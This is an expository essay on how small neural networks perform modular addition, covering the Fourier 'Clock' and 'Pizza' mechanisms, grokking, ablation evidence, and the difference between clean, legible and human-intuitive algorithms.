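# Exact but non-human algorithms in neural networks, and the difference between clean and legible

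## The two pictures of network computation and the three properties they mix

A person adding 58 and 67 on paper works in columns. They add 8 and 7 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 1, 5 and 6 to get 12, which gives 125. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set gradually by training on examples. It can add correctly without columns or carries. It may instead place each number at a point on a circle, rotate the first point by the second number's angle, and take the answer from the point's final position.

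Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such methods. Anyone with a network's weights can write out its whole calculation as a single enormous formula. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that such a formula would be useless for explaining how the network behaves in a given case. An explanation has to identify the parts that matter and show how they produce the answer together. Arithmetic is a popular test case because the right answers are beyond dispute and several quite different methods lead to them.

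### A clean algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Researchers mostly describe what they find in one of two ways. Some say that training has left an algorithm in the weights, meaning a single procedure of a few steps that accounts for the network's answers over a whole class of inputs. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program, which assumes that there is something like source code to recover. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) extends the idea to deep learning as a whole. It proposes that training amounts to a search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts, and that a network that handles new inputs has replaced thousands of stored answers with a compact procedure. This is a hypothesis, and according to the post, the evidence shows only that networks can sometimes learn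 such solutions.

Someone with this picture will expect the network to be right on every input of the relevant kind, seen or unseen, and the investigation to end with a short write-up. The word "algorithm" alone encourages these expectations. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) treats algorithms and neural networks as complementary opposites, because algorithms generalize so well that a few dozen are enough for most software engineers' whole careers, while networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data.

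The rival picture is the bag of heuristics. A heuristic here is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers without determining the answer alone. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) described arithmetic in large language models this way. The phrase had already appeared in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), which examined a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. One of the network's rules is roughly that if a player has just taken square A4, and B4 and C4 both hold pieces, the network leans towards counting B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and the network then needs more of its later layers to get those squares right.

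A mechanism of this kind should occasionally fail in unusual cases that none of the rules handles well. About one in ten thousand of the Othello network's top predictions is indeed an illegal move, which a simple program for the game would never make. When the post appeared, it was still a conjecture that these failures occur in unusual positions, and the post did not rule out that the network has a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

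Popular accounts put the contrast more starkly. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes today's systems as collections of disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. It illustrates the weakness of this approach with a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, the street map implicit in the model's directions contained many streets that do not exist, some joining distant intersections. This is good evidence that the model's method worked only for the undisturbed city, but much weaker evidence about what the rules inside the model look like or whether a person would recognise any of them.

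Writers also disagree about what the word "heuristic" excludes. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes a network that starts with a "bad heuristic model", which only memorises its training data, and later finds a "clever mathematical algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues, however, distinguish a bag of heuristics from memorisation. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, which defends the strongest form of the view, argues that networks generalise by combining heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" and concedes that practically any computation can be broken down into such functions if the bag can be as large as needed. Under that definition, knowing that a network uses heuristics does little to help predict where it will fail.

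The algorithm picture also implicitly includes resemblance to human methods, alongside reliability and breadth. When Nikankin and colleagues ask whether language models use robust algorithms, their example of one is the vertical addition that children learn. Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, contrasts bags of heuristics with "human-like internal models". A network that adds by turning points on circles is hard to classify under this scheme, because its method can be exact on every input but is unlike the way children add.

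### Precision, generality and human intuitiveness

Precision, generality and human intuitiveness are separate properties. Precision is how close a mechanism's outputs are to the right answers on the inputs it covers. Generality is how wide a range of inputs or tasks it covers. Human intuitiveness is how closely it resembles a procedure a person would think of.

Precision and generality are different properties. A times table gives exact answers for the 144 products up to 12 × 12, but it doesn't include 13 × 17. Rounding both numbers before multiplying works for any pair, but the result is nearly always a little off.

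A method can be precise without being intuitive. To find the weekday of a date, most people would count forward from a day they know. Zeller's congruence, a nineteenth-century formula, treats January and February as months 13 and 14 of the previous year, adds one to the month number, multiplies by 13/5, rounds down, and continues with similar arithmetic. It always gives the right day, but hardly anyone would come up with it unprompted. A method can also be intuitive but imprecise. Guessing a stranger's age from their face comes naturally, but the guess is often wrong by years.

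Generality and intuitiveness differ too. Someone lost in their home town looks for a church or a shop they know, which is intuitive but doesn't work in an unfamiliar town. A satellite receiver can find its position almost anywhere under open sky by comparing the arrival times of radio signals, but people don't do that calculation to find their way.

Precision is relative to the inputs that a mechanism covers, so one could make any mechanism look precise by shrinking its coverage to the cases it gets right. A claim of precision therefore needs a statement of coverage that does not depend on where the mechanism succeeded. Human intuitiveness depends on the person, since a signal engineer will think of circles and waves long before a ten-year-old does.

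A mechanism is compact if it has a description much shorter than a table of all inputs and answers. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the column method fits on a postcard. Compactness can be hard to see when looking at a mechanism's individual parts. A reader's comment under the *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* post gives the example of a textbook circuit that adds two numbers by doing many small logical checks at once. The individual gates don't reveal an algorithm, but even a long list of such checks is compact if a short recipe generates the right circuit for numbers of every length.

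A clean mechanism is precise and compact, whether or not people find it natural. A legible mechanism has steps that a trained person can follow well enough to predict what it will do. Mechanisms are often both clean and legible, but neither property guarantees the other. The Othello rule about A4 is perfectly legible but sometimes wrong. In the other direction, the Alignment Research Center expects, in *Competing with sampling*, that the structures inside most networks will be far too complex for people to understand fully. It proposes writing explanations in a formal language for another algorithm to use, and accepts that such an explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

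Legibility also differs from human intuitiveness, and ordinary usage is loosest about this distinction. A method is legible if a trained person can follow it once it is written down, and intuitive if a person would have thought of it. Anyone with school arithmetic can follow Zeller's congruence, but almost no one would have invented it. *Deep learning as program synthesis* calls the circle method of addition "human-interpretable", which is fair for people who remember some trigonometry. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a study of networks that add, uses the phrase "familiar algorithms" in a similar context. Such algorithms may be familiar to the paper's readers, but not to someone who adds in columns.

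### The parts of a network

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) describes the standard proposal that a network must have parts corresponding to an algorithm's steps in order to carry it out. Morrison thinks researchers have found too few such parts for the proposal to work, and offers an alternative. Even so, most of the evidence about arithmetic in networks consists of claims about which part does what, so readers need to know something about the parts.

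The form of a network's input limits how it can compute. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 112. Such a network receives 58 as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all zero except for a 1 in the place reserved for 58. The vector does not contain the digits 5 and 8. Any two different numbers are equally far apart in this code, which means 58 is no closer to 59 than to 3. Each number is in effect an arbitrary symbol, so the network cannot use column addition unless it first builds digits for itself. Large language models often receive numbers in a similar way. Llama3-8B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, has a single symbol for each whole number up to 1,000.

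The first layer replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a list of decimal numbers (128 in the networks of Nanda and colleagues). Training adjusts these numbers, which can give an arbitrary symbol a position relative to the others, such as a place on a circle.

Further on comes a hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive the neuron passes it on, and if the total is negative the neuron outputs zero. This cut-off is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

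$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A single neuron of this type can scale its inputs, add them and cut off the result, but it has no operation for multiplying one input by another. Papers usually call the whole layer an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Many of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each input symbol, and attention moves information between the lists. For a given position, an attention head computes how much weight to put on each position available to it, takes a weighted combination of what those positions hold, and uses the result to update the list at the given position. The weights change with the input. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of attention letting a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class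 because it was easy". In the addition networks, the input has three symbols, the two numbers and an equals sign. The network produces the answer at the equals sign, so attention has to bring information about both numbers there.

At the end, the network produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is the output. A mechanism therefore has to give the right answer a high score and keep the other 112 scores lower.

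To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes part of the computation, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what fails. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the network into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a language model on a sentence about the capital of France and store its internal values. They then run it on the same sentence with Germany in place of France, and overwrite one component with its stored value from the French run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information on which the answer depended. Finding the information in a component is weaker evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Ablation can damage more than the function under study, because networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons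 and use one neuron for several purposes.

### Clock arithmetic and points on a circle

The task of the small addition networks is addition modulo p, which works like arithmetic on a clock face with p positions instead of twelve. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which exceeds 12 by 2. With p = 113, the sum of 58 and 67 is 12, because 125 exceeds 113 by 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a researcher can check all of them.

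Circles suit this arithmetic because a full turn returns to the same point. If each number a is placed at angle 2πa/p on a circle of radius 1, the p numbers are equally spaced. Then 58 lies at about 184.78 degrees and 67 at about 213.45 degrees. Their sum is 398.23 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38.23 degrees, the position of 12.

A network holds lists of numbers, so it needs coordinates rather than angles. The cosine of an angle is the horizontal coordinate of the point at that angle, and the sine is its vertical coordinate:

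$$a \;\mapsto\; \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right).$$

The whole number k is the frequency. Going from one number to the next moves the point k positions around the circle, so changing k from 1 to 5 puts the numbers in a different order. When p is prime, as 113 is, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own position. These sines and cosines are Fourier features, which repeat with a fixed period as a grows.

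These networks also became known for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and then, much later and apparently suddenly, generalises. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100%. The change inside the network was gradual. The general mechanism formed while the memorised answers were still present, and accuracy jumped as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed those answers.

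## Modular addition by rotating round a circle

The general mechanism that formed inside the grokking network adds by rotation. The network places each input number on a few circles, combines the two rotations on every circle, and scores each candidate answer by how close it is to the combined rotation. Nanda and colleagues called this the Fourier multiplication algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "multiplication" refers to the step that combines the rotations, which multiplies sines by cosines. Later papers often call the algorithm the Clock, a name from *The Clock and the Pizza*.

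### The steps of the algorithm

At frequency k, a number's point turns by the angle

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

each time the number grows by one. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of w_k a and of w_k b at a handful of frequencies. This requires no calculation, since training only has to fill each number's row in the embedding table with the right values.

The attention and neuron layers then combine the two rotations. Write θ for the angle w_k a and φ for the angle w_k b, so that θ + φ is w_k(a+b). The school identities for adding angles give the coordinates of the combined point:

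$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

Every product on the right has one factor from a and one from b, so these products combine the two numbers. The method involves no carrying, and it needs no separate step to subtract p from a sum that is too large, because an angle that passes 360 degrees still points to the correct position on the circle.

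The output weights compare the combined rotation with each candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the network can store as weights, so a weighted sum is enough to compute the cosine of the angle between the combined rotation and the position of c. This cosine equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate.

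The same weights also add up the results from all the frequencies in use:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the positive number α_k sets how much frequency k counts.

### Five plus four, modulo seven

With p = 7 the whole calculation fits on a page. The right answer to 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 exceeds 7 by 2. At frequency 1 the seven numbers stand 51.43 degrees apart. That puts 5 at 257.14 degrees, with cosine −0.2225 and sine −0.9749, and 4 at 205.71 degrees, with cosine −0.9010 and sine −0.4339. The identities give

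$$\cos: \ (-0.2225)(-0.9010) - (-0.9749)(-0.4339) = -0.2225$$

$$\sin: \ (-0.9749)(-0.9010) + (-0.2225)(-0.4339) = 0.9749$$

The point with these coordinates lies at 102.86 degrees, which is the position of 2. Comparing it with all seven candidates, and repeating the exercise at frequencies 2 and 3, produces these scores:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
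| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 by itself gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Each frequency has different runners-up, and when the scores are added across frequencies, the runners-up's advantages over the other wrong answers cancel exactly.

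Each wrong candidate scores −0.5 because its cosines at frequencies 0 to 6 belong to seven evenly spaced points on the circle, so they add up to zero. Frequency 0 contributes 1, which leaves −1 for the other six. Frequencies 1 and 6 always give the same cosine, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 4, so frequencies 1, 2 and 3 contribute half of −1. The same argument works for any odd prime. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and using all of them equally would give the right answer a score of 56 and every other candidate −0.5.

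### Why one frequency is fragile

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are 3.19 degrees apart. The cosine of 3.19 degrees is about 0.9985, so with a single frequency the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the closest wrong answers. Changing the frequency changes which wrong answers are closest, but not the size of the gap. For 58 + 67 = 12 (mod 113), the closest wrong answers are 11 and 13 at frequency 1, and 4 and 20 at frequency 14.

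*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* describes the method with one circle as imprecise, because answers near the right one also score highly. This description is too harsh for exact arithmetic, where the right answer always scores highest. But a network only approximates the sines, cosines and products, and an error of a fifth of a percent could change the answer. Larger weights would widen the gap between the right answer's score and those of its neighbours, but they would also magnify the errors, and weight decay penalises large weights.

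Several frequencies together fix this. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The next table shows how these score candidates 8 and 16 places away from the right answer, which are the rivals that frequency 14 separates worst:

| Frequency | Right answer | 8 places away | 16 places away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
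| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 almost cancels the first rival's score at frequency 14 but does little to the second's, which frequency 52 lowers. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer, 12, scores 5 and the best of the other 112 candidates scores 2.59, so the gap has grown from 0.0015 to about 2.4. The strongest rivals are now 28 and 109. The neighbours of 12, 11 and 13, score about −1.97, so a small error in this mechanism wouldn't produce the near miss one expects from a person.

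Five frequencies are far fewer than 56, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why so few can be enough. It treats the scores as a plain sum of cosines at randomly chosen frequencies, and shows that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. The largest possible margin still requires all the frequencies. The result describes how the number grows with p, so it doesn't predict five for p = 113.

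### How the mechanism came to light

The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 passes through the 30% of pairs in its training set. They left out some standard transformer components to make the weights easier to analyse.

No one was looking for circles when Tom Lieberum, one of the paper's authors, set up an early version of the network and noticed that its internal values were surprisingly periodic. A plot of how strongly an attention head attends to the first number, across all pairs of inputs, repeats at regular intervals, and so do the plots for individual neurons. These patterns appear even though nothing in the one-hot input code is periodic.

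A Fourier transform suits periodic patterns because it rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 pairs of sine and cosine waves, and an arbitrary list needs nearly all of them. When Nanda applied the transform to the embedding table, only six frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. He then worked through the weights and recognised the trigonometric identities.

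The explanation is more credible because Nanda did not start with the algorithm and search for signs of it. But someone who infers an algorithm from a set of weights can also read too much into them, and periodicity alone is compatible with several ways of combining the two numbers.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues support the account with evidence from the periodic structure, the output weights, the behaviour of individual neurons and ablations. The periodic structure extends to the output. As functions of the two inputs, the logits could contain thousands of combinations of waves, but only twenty have a significant size, namely the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

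The second line of evidence concerns the map from neurons to logits, a 113 × 512 table of weights. If the network uses this algorithm, the table should only read off a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, ten directions in all. A table built from those ten directions differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of the real table's norm.

Nanda and colleagues then checked what the neurons contribute along each direction. At frequency 14, the coefficients along the cosine direction are 44.6 for the product of the two cosines and −43.6 for the product of the two sines, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires. Along each of the ten directions, a single term of the form cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the network's actual values. The formula for the logits, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains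 95% of the variance across all 113 × 113 × 113 scores.

Individual neurons fit the account too. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explain over 85% of the variance. A neuron's output weights also match its frequency. For example, the 44 neurons that respond to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

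A formula can fit a network's activity well and still miss the part that produces the answer, so the strongest evidence comes from changing the network. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect of such changes using the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and always assigning the right answer a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

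| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced by their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neuron outputs limited to the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All but the key frequencies removed from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neuron outputs limited to the terms cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits replaced by the fitted sum of cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
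| The ten directions removed, everything else kept | 5.27 |

The network does well with only the parts that the account names, and does worse than guessing without them. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing any other single frequency does no harm. Incidental damage from the ablation is unlikely to explain the drop in performance, because removing everything the account leaves out slightly improves the network.

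The simplified formula has a lower loss than the network it describes because it leaves out 5% of the variance. That 5% sometimes widens the gap between the right answer and its rivals, and sometimes narrows it. Loss falls exponentially as the gap widens, so narrowing the gap raises the loss more than widening it by the same amount lowers it. With a single rival, for example, a gap of 15 points gives a loss of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the gap is instead 14 half of the time and 16 the other half, the average loss rises to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. Some of the variation that the formula removes is probably left over from the memorised answers, and would help on the training pairs but act as noise on the rest.

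The improvement shows that the network's accuracy doesn't come from the omitted 5%. Five fitted coefficients are also far too few to store the answers to thousands of unseen pairs. The network does deviate slightly from the formula, but these errors are harmless on this task.

Nanda and colleagues used the same ablation to date the gradual change during training. Removing the key frequencies from the logits did little damage to performance on the training pairs for roughly the first 1,400 passes. The damage then grew steadily until pass 9,400, just before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped.

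### Exact on the inputs, distorted between them

Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) studied the same network in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*. They confirmed that it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, then investigated how it handles points that don't correspond to whole numbers.

In an ideal rotation, if b stays fixed and the point for a moves around a tiny circle, the output also traces a tiny circle. In the trained network, the output typically traces an ellipse 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it is wide, depending on the frequency. In some regions, a clockwise movement of the input even produces an anticlockwise movement of the output. This reversal happened at about 1% of the sampled points for frequency 14 and at 21% for frequency 42.

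These measurements isolate one frequency at a time and cover only the neuron layer's contribution, so they don't describe the whole network's behaviour. The distortion also had almost no relation to how far the right answer's score was ahead of the others on real addition questions. Training never tested the network between the 113 positions, so nothing pushed it to be accurate there. The network is precise in the sense that it gives the right answer for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, but its neuron layer would not work well as a general device for rotating points.

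### Other networks that add in this way

Four more training runs with the same design but different random starting weights also produced the algorithm. Each resulting network used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the prime, and concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some variation of the algorithm.

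The fit varies a fair amount between networks. The sum of cosines explains between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits for nearly all of them, but only 64% for one that trained on 80% of the pairs and uses two frequencies. That network still gets more than 99.95% of its test answers right. A sceptic could reasonably say that high accuracy and a few dominant frequencies don't show that a network uses the exact formula, and that each network needs its own check.

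A stronger test is whether a different kind of network learns the same method. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113, again with 30% of the pairs. A recurrent network reads the symbols one at a time and, without attention, updates a single list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step. Here the hidden state has 256 entries, and the neurons use a smooth cut-off instead of a ReLU.

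The six frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54 dominate at every stage of the recurrent network. Twelve independent directions in the output weights are enough to keep accuracy at 100%. That is two for each frequency, which matches one sine and one cosine. After the network has read both numbers, its hidden state contains the sine and cosine of w(a+b) at each frequency, with errors of about 0.3% to 1.7%. Other runs, trained on up to 70% of the pairs, used six to eight frequencies.

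Rangamani also removed the frequencies from the output weights one after another:

| Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 2 | 28.3% |
| 1 | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0.9% (chance) |

This result shows how fragile a single circle is in a real network. With exact arithmetic, the one remaining frequency would still give the right answer every time. But the hidden state represents that frequency with an error of about 1.4%, and the margin over the next-best answer is only 0.15%, so the errors would easily exceed it.

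Removing any single frequency from the recurrent network leaves accuracy at 99.4% or more, while removing any key frequency from the transformer increases its loss. These results are compatible because the loss can rise many times over as the right answer's lead shrinks, before any answer changes.

Rangamani calls the result a complete description of how the recurrent network solves the task, which slightly overstates it. The fits show that the hidden state contains the right sines and cosines, but not how the recurrent step produces them. Individual directions in the earlier layers also mix several frequencies, so directions pair neatly with frequencies only at the output.

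Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, trained a transformer in which every weight between the embedding and the output layer is either −1 or +1. He hoped this restriction might favour a simpler, discrete procedure that people would find easier to read. The network instead showed the same kind of periodic structure with more noise, which made it harder to interpret. Li notes that he did not establish exactly which algorithm it learned.

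The method also works for multiplication if the numbers are relabelled. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 3⁵ leaves remainder 5 and 3⁴ leaves remainder 4, so we can multiply 5 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 9. The remainders repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 = 20 also leaves remainder 6. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition on a circle. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this relabelling to analyse a transformer trained on modular multiplication. An earlier study that kept the ordinary numbering had found all frequencies in use and no clear structure.

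### The multiplication that remained unexplained

The account gives little detail on how the network computes the products in the angle-addition identities, even though a ReLU neuron has no multiplication operation.

Attention does some of the work. Two of the four heads each operate at a single frequency, 35 for one and 52 for the other. The weight that such a head puts on the first number is close to

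$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha\,(\cos w a - \cos w b),$$

leaving out a smaller sine term, and the second number gets the remaining 1 − A. If the head carries cos(wa) from the first position and cos(wb) from the second, its output is

$$A\cos wa + (1-A)\cos wb = \tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb) + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)^2.$$

Multiplying out the square gives the term −2α cos(wa)cos(wb), which is one of the products used in the identities. It also gives squares of the individual cosines, which the later layers have to cancel.

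The other two heads mostly strengthen the original sines and cosines, so the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 seem to come mainly from the neuron layer. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain these products and that the network depends on them, but did not derive the products from the cut-off that each neuron applies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) goes further for a simpler network of two fully connected layers, and explains quantitatively how neurons that each respond to one frequency combine into the whole mechanism.

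A formula can fit the logits well without correctly describing how the neurons multiply. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined a network in which the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits, even though part of the neuron layer used the Pizza variant.

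## How a layer of simple neurons carries out the multiplication

A layer of neurons can multiply two numbers without a multiplication operation if each neuron's response is curved or bent instead of straight. Squaring is the simplest case, because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy, much like the squared term in the attention heads. The bend at zero in a ReLU neuron's response can have a similar effect, although the neuron doesn't square its input.

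### Squaring neurons

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights with which a layer of squaring neurons adds modulo p. Let θ = w_k a and φ = w_k b be the angles of the two numbers, as before. A neuron with frequency k first computes

$$\cos(\theta+\delta_1) + \cos(\varphi+\delta_2),$$

where the phases δ₁ and δ₂ are fixed shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. The square of this total is

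$$1 + \tfrac12\cos(2\theta+2\delta_1) + \tfrac12\cos(2\varphi+2\delta_2) + \cos(\theta-\varphi+\delta_1-\delta_2) + \cos(\theta+\varphi+\delta_1+\delta_2).$$

Only the last term depends on a + b. Gromov sets the weight from the neuron to candidate c at cos(w_k c + δ₁ + δ₂). Multiplying the last term by this weight gives ½cos(w_k(a+b−c)), in which the phases have cancelled, plus a remainder. Every other part of the result still contains a phase. If the phases are random, those parts mostly cancel when the network sums over N neurons, so their total typically grows only like the square root of N, while the total of the phase-free terms grows in proportion to N.

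The weights are given by exact formulas, but the output is an approximation that improves as the layer gets wider. This is why *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the weights as implementing the Fourier method in the limit of infinite width.

Gromov's trained networks have nearly the same weights as the formula. Their neurons are periodic, and the phase of each neuron's output weights is close to the sum of its two input phases. The trained networks reach 100% accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs with random phases, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the unwanted terms better. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that Gromov showed only that each neuron has a single frequency, which would not establish the algorithm. That objection overlooks the match between the phases, although Gromov didn't test either pattern by ablation.

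Gromov's proof covers only squaring neurons. He shows by experiment that the same weights also work with ReLU neurons if the layer is wider. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* likewise uses ReLU neurons in its experiments and squaring neurons in its theory.

The recipe also works for any task that adds one function of a to one function of b. For a² + b² modulo p, replacing a and b with their squares in the input weights is enough. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the recipe to sums of more than two numbers. A network with 5,000 hidden neurons learned to add four numbers modulo 11 from half of the 14,641 possible inputs, and its weights became periodic like those of the explicit solution. Gromov had no explicit weights for tasks that mix the inputs more thoroughly. On a³ + ab² + b, his trained network never got more than 1% of unseen cases right.

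### The Pizza mechanism

*The Clock and the Pizza* examined transformers whose attention always gives both numbers the same weight. The neuron layer then receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, so attention can't supply any products. Adding two points on a circle gives

$$(\cos\theta+\cos\varphi,\ \sin\theta+\sin\varphi) = 2\cos\tfrac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta+\varphi}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta+\varphi}{2}\right).$$

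Since θ − φ = 2πk(a−b)/p, this is a vector of length 2|cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. It points along the midpoint angle πk(a+b)/p, or in the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. Halving the vector gives the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle.

Modulo 7, four pairs add up to 2. At frequency 1 their averages lie here:

| Pair | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
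|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.43° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.43° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231.43° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.43° | 0.22 |

The two directions are exactly opposite, so all four averages lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other six answers has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, which explains the name Pizza.

The network has to treat the two ends of a line alike, and doubling the angle achieves this. Twice 51.43 degrees is 102.86 degrees, and twice 231.43 degrees is a full turn plus 102.86 degrees, which is the position of 2 on the circle. Doubling needs no multiplication, because

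$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

with an error of at most 0.17. A similar combination of absolute values approximates sin 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting scores are

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

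### Pairs that one circle can't see

If two numbers are directly opposite each other on a circle, their average is the centre, where all the lines meet, so that circle contains no information about their sum. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the value used in *The Clock and the Pizza*, the most nearly opposite pairs at each frequency have an average only 0.027 from the centre.

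Which pairs these are depends on the frequency. The main Pizza network in the paper relies on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the factor |cos(πk(a−b)/59)| for the differences that cause the most trouble:

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Frequency 44 gives almost no signal for numbers that differ by 2, such as 30 and 32, but frequency 3 gives a strong one. Every row has at least one usable entry. The extra circles in a Pizza network separate the right answer from its neighbours, as in the Clock, and also provide a signal for pairs where another circle gives almost none.

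The experiments fit this account. When the researchers kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. A Clock network was still 100% accurate with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

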